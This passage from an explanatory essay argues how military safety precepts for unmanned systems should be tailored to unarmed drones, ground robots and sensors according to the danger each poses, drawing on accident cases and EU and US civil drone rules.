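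Even if whoever fires is responsible and the rules on consent and target selection already apply to the gun, the gun crew can't verify a position that only the drone has measured. Demmick noted that commanders might combine systems whose designers never meant them to work together. For such a combination, the sensor should come under OSP-1 and OSP-3, with its accuracy and the age of its data counted as part of its state. Extending OSP-8 to the camera would add little, because the camera fires nothing and the person consenting to the shot is the one who needs to see these figures.

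### The case for leaving unarmed systems alone

The same safeguard adds proportionally more cost and weight to a small drone than to a large aircraft. Suppose a separate abort radio costs $200 and weighs 40 grams. Neither figure matters on a large surveillance aircraft, but on a 250-gram camera drone that costs $1,000, the radio adds 20% to the price and 16% to the weight. Fitting it to 10,000 of these drones would cost $2 million. A crew can usually stop such a drone by cutting its motors over the normal link. Even if that link fails, the drone is unlikely to kill anyone when it comes down.

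Delay can be dangerous too. A bomb-disposal robot replaces a person who would otherwise stand next to the bomb. If a programme spends three months documenting why OSP-8 doesn't apply to it, technicians keep doing the job by hand during that time and gain nothing from the wait.

But skipping the work does not always save time. After the 2025 collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, according to Jeans. The Chancellorsville spent about six months under repair. These cases show that accidents with unarmed systems can cause long delays, though they don't prove that a safety review would have been quicker.

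The most serious objection to applying the same rules may be overuse. If crews must treat every small quadcopter as unsafe until somebody has verified its state, most of their checks will find nothing that could have hurt anyone. They may then start signing the checklist without looking, even when a robot returns with a loaded gun. Similarly, a programme office that has to explain dozens of irrelevant precepts may write a standard paragraph for each, and reviewers may stop reading before they reach the one that matters.

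The people involved in the Chancellorsville accident had come to think a hit was extremely unlikely, which shows how routine can weaken attention. But a 206-kg drone aimed at a ship was a real hazard, and the accident also shows that a weak response to such a hazard can have serious consequences. The objection is therefore a good reason to exempt trivial risks from detailed checks, but not to exempt every unarmed system.

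### Civil aviation's approach

Civil aviation authorities base their rules on the danger a flight creates. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 divides drone operations into three categories. In the open category, drones under 25 kg can fly within the pilot's sight and up to 120 metres high without prior authorisation, subject to further limits. In the specific category, the operator normally assesses the risk and obtains an authorisation. The certified category covers the most dangerous operations, such as carrying passengers, under rules much like those for crewed aviation.

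SORA, a European method for assessing specific operations, considers the drone's size and speed, the people below and the other aircraft nearby. The greater the risk, the more evidence the operator has to provide. It would have put the Fire Scout and a small camera drone in very different groups, although neither carried a weapon.

US rules also set limits on injury. A 2021 Federal Aviation Administration rule allows one category of small drone to fly over people if a collision would cause no more injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (about 15 joules) of energy. A 250-gram drone moving at 10 metres per second has 12.5 joules of kinetic energy. The one-tonne vehicle in the earlier example has more than 3,000 times the limit. Classifying machines by impact energy separates the harmless from the dangerous far better than classifying them as armed or unarmed.

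However, civil rules can't replace the precepts. They generally don't cover military aircraft, and they don't cover ground robots. At sea, the Lake Erie investigators found no standard for the visibility, collision avoidance or safe navigation of unmanned boats, an area in which the Navy had already had two accidents. They issued six recommendations. Civil rules also offer little guidance on a robot that returns with nerve agent on its tracks, or on an enemy who jams its radio.

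The Department treated the two approaches as compatible. The 2007 precepts, as Demmick presented them, covered disaster relief and border patrol, and called for designs to meet civil transport and aviation requirements for peacetime use. An unarmed military drone flying near an airport needs both civil limits on where it may go and military rules about who controls it.

### Tailoring the rules to the danger

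Both guides let a programme adapt the precepts to its own system and record the reasons. This answers the objection about irrelevant rules, since an office can dismiss OSP-8 in one sentence if nothing on the vehicle can fire. A programme can also match the strength of a safeguard to the risk. The table shows what a sensible adaptation might look like.

| System | Rules to apply in full | Rules to reduce or drop |
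|---|---|---|
| 250-gram camera drone | OSP-1 and OSP-3, as a short check before flight | OSP-4 and OSP-8 dropped; OSP-10 met by cutting the motors over the normal link |
| Bomb-disposal robot | OSP-2, OSP-3 and OSP-5, with care over anything in its gripper | OSP-8 dropped, unless the robot fires a device to disrupt bombs |
| One-tonne supply vehicle | OSP-1, OSP-9, OSP-10 and OSP-12; OSP-4 adapted to the engine | OSP-8 dropped |
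| Fast target drone | OSP-3, OSP-7 and OSP-10, with a separate path for the abort command | OSP-8 dropped |
| Fixed ground sensor | OSP-1 and OSP-5 | OSP-7 to OSP-10 mostly dropped |

Someone has to look at the actual machine to decide which rules apply, as the entry for bomb-disposal robots shows. Some of these robots carry a device that fires water or a solid projectile to break up a bomb. Nobody would normally call these robots armed, but the device can kill a person standing in front of it, so OSP-4 applies and OSP-8 probably should too.

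Tailoring alone doesn't prevent overuse, because a programme can still copy standard answers into every line. A short first screening would help. The office could ask whether the system can kill or seriously injure someone by moving, by releasing energy or by what it brings back, and whether its data could direct a weapon. If every answer is no, a brief record would be enough; otherwise, the office would go through the rules properly.

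Independent review is weaker for unarmed systems. Weapons-safety boards examine weapons, so they may never review an unarmed vehicle. In that case, nobody outside the programme may have the job of questioning an office that wants to drop a rule. A one-tonne robot that works among people should have an outside reviewer for the same reason an armed one does, even if the review is shorter.

A dropped rule should also apply again when the reason for dropping it ends. PSP-4 already calls for a safety assessment of design changes, but a soldier who fits a grenade to a camera drone at the front may not consider that a design change, and the programme office may never hear of it. The approval for an unarmed platform should therefore state that fitting any weapon cancels it. Units that expect to arm their drones could get a second set of checks in advance, with OSP-4 and OSP-8 restored.
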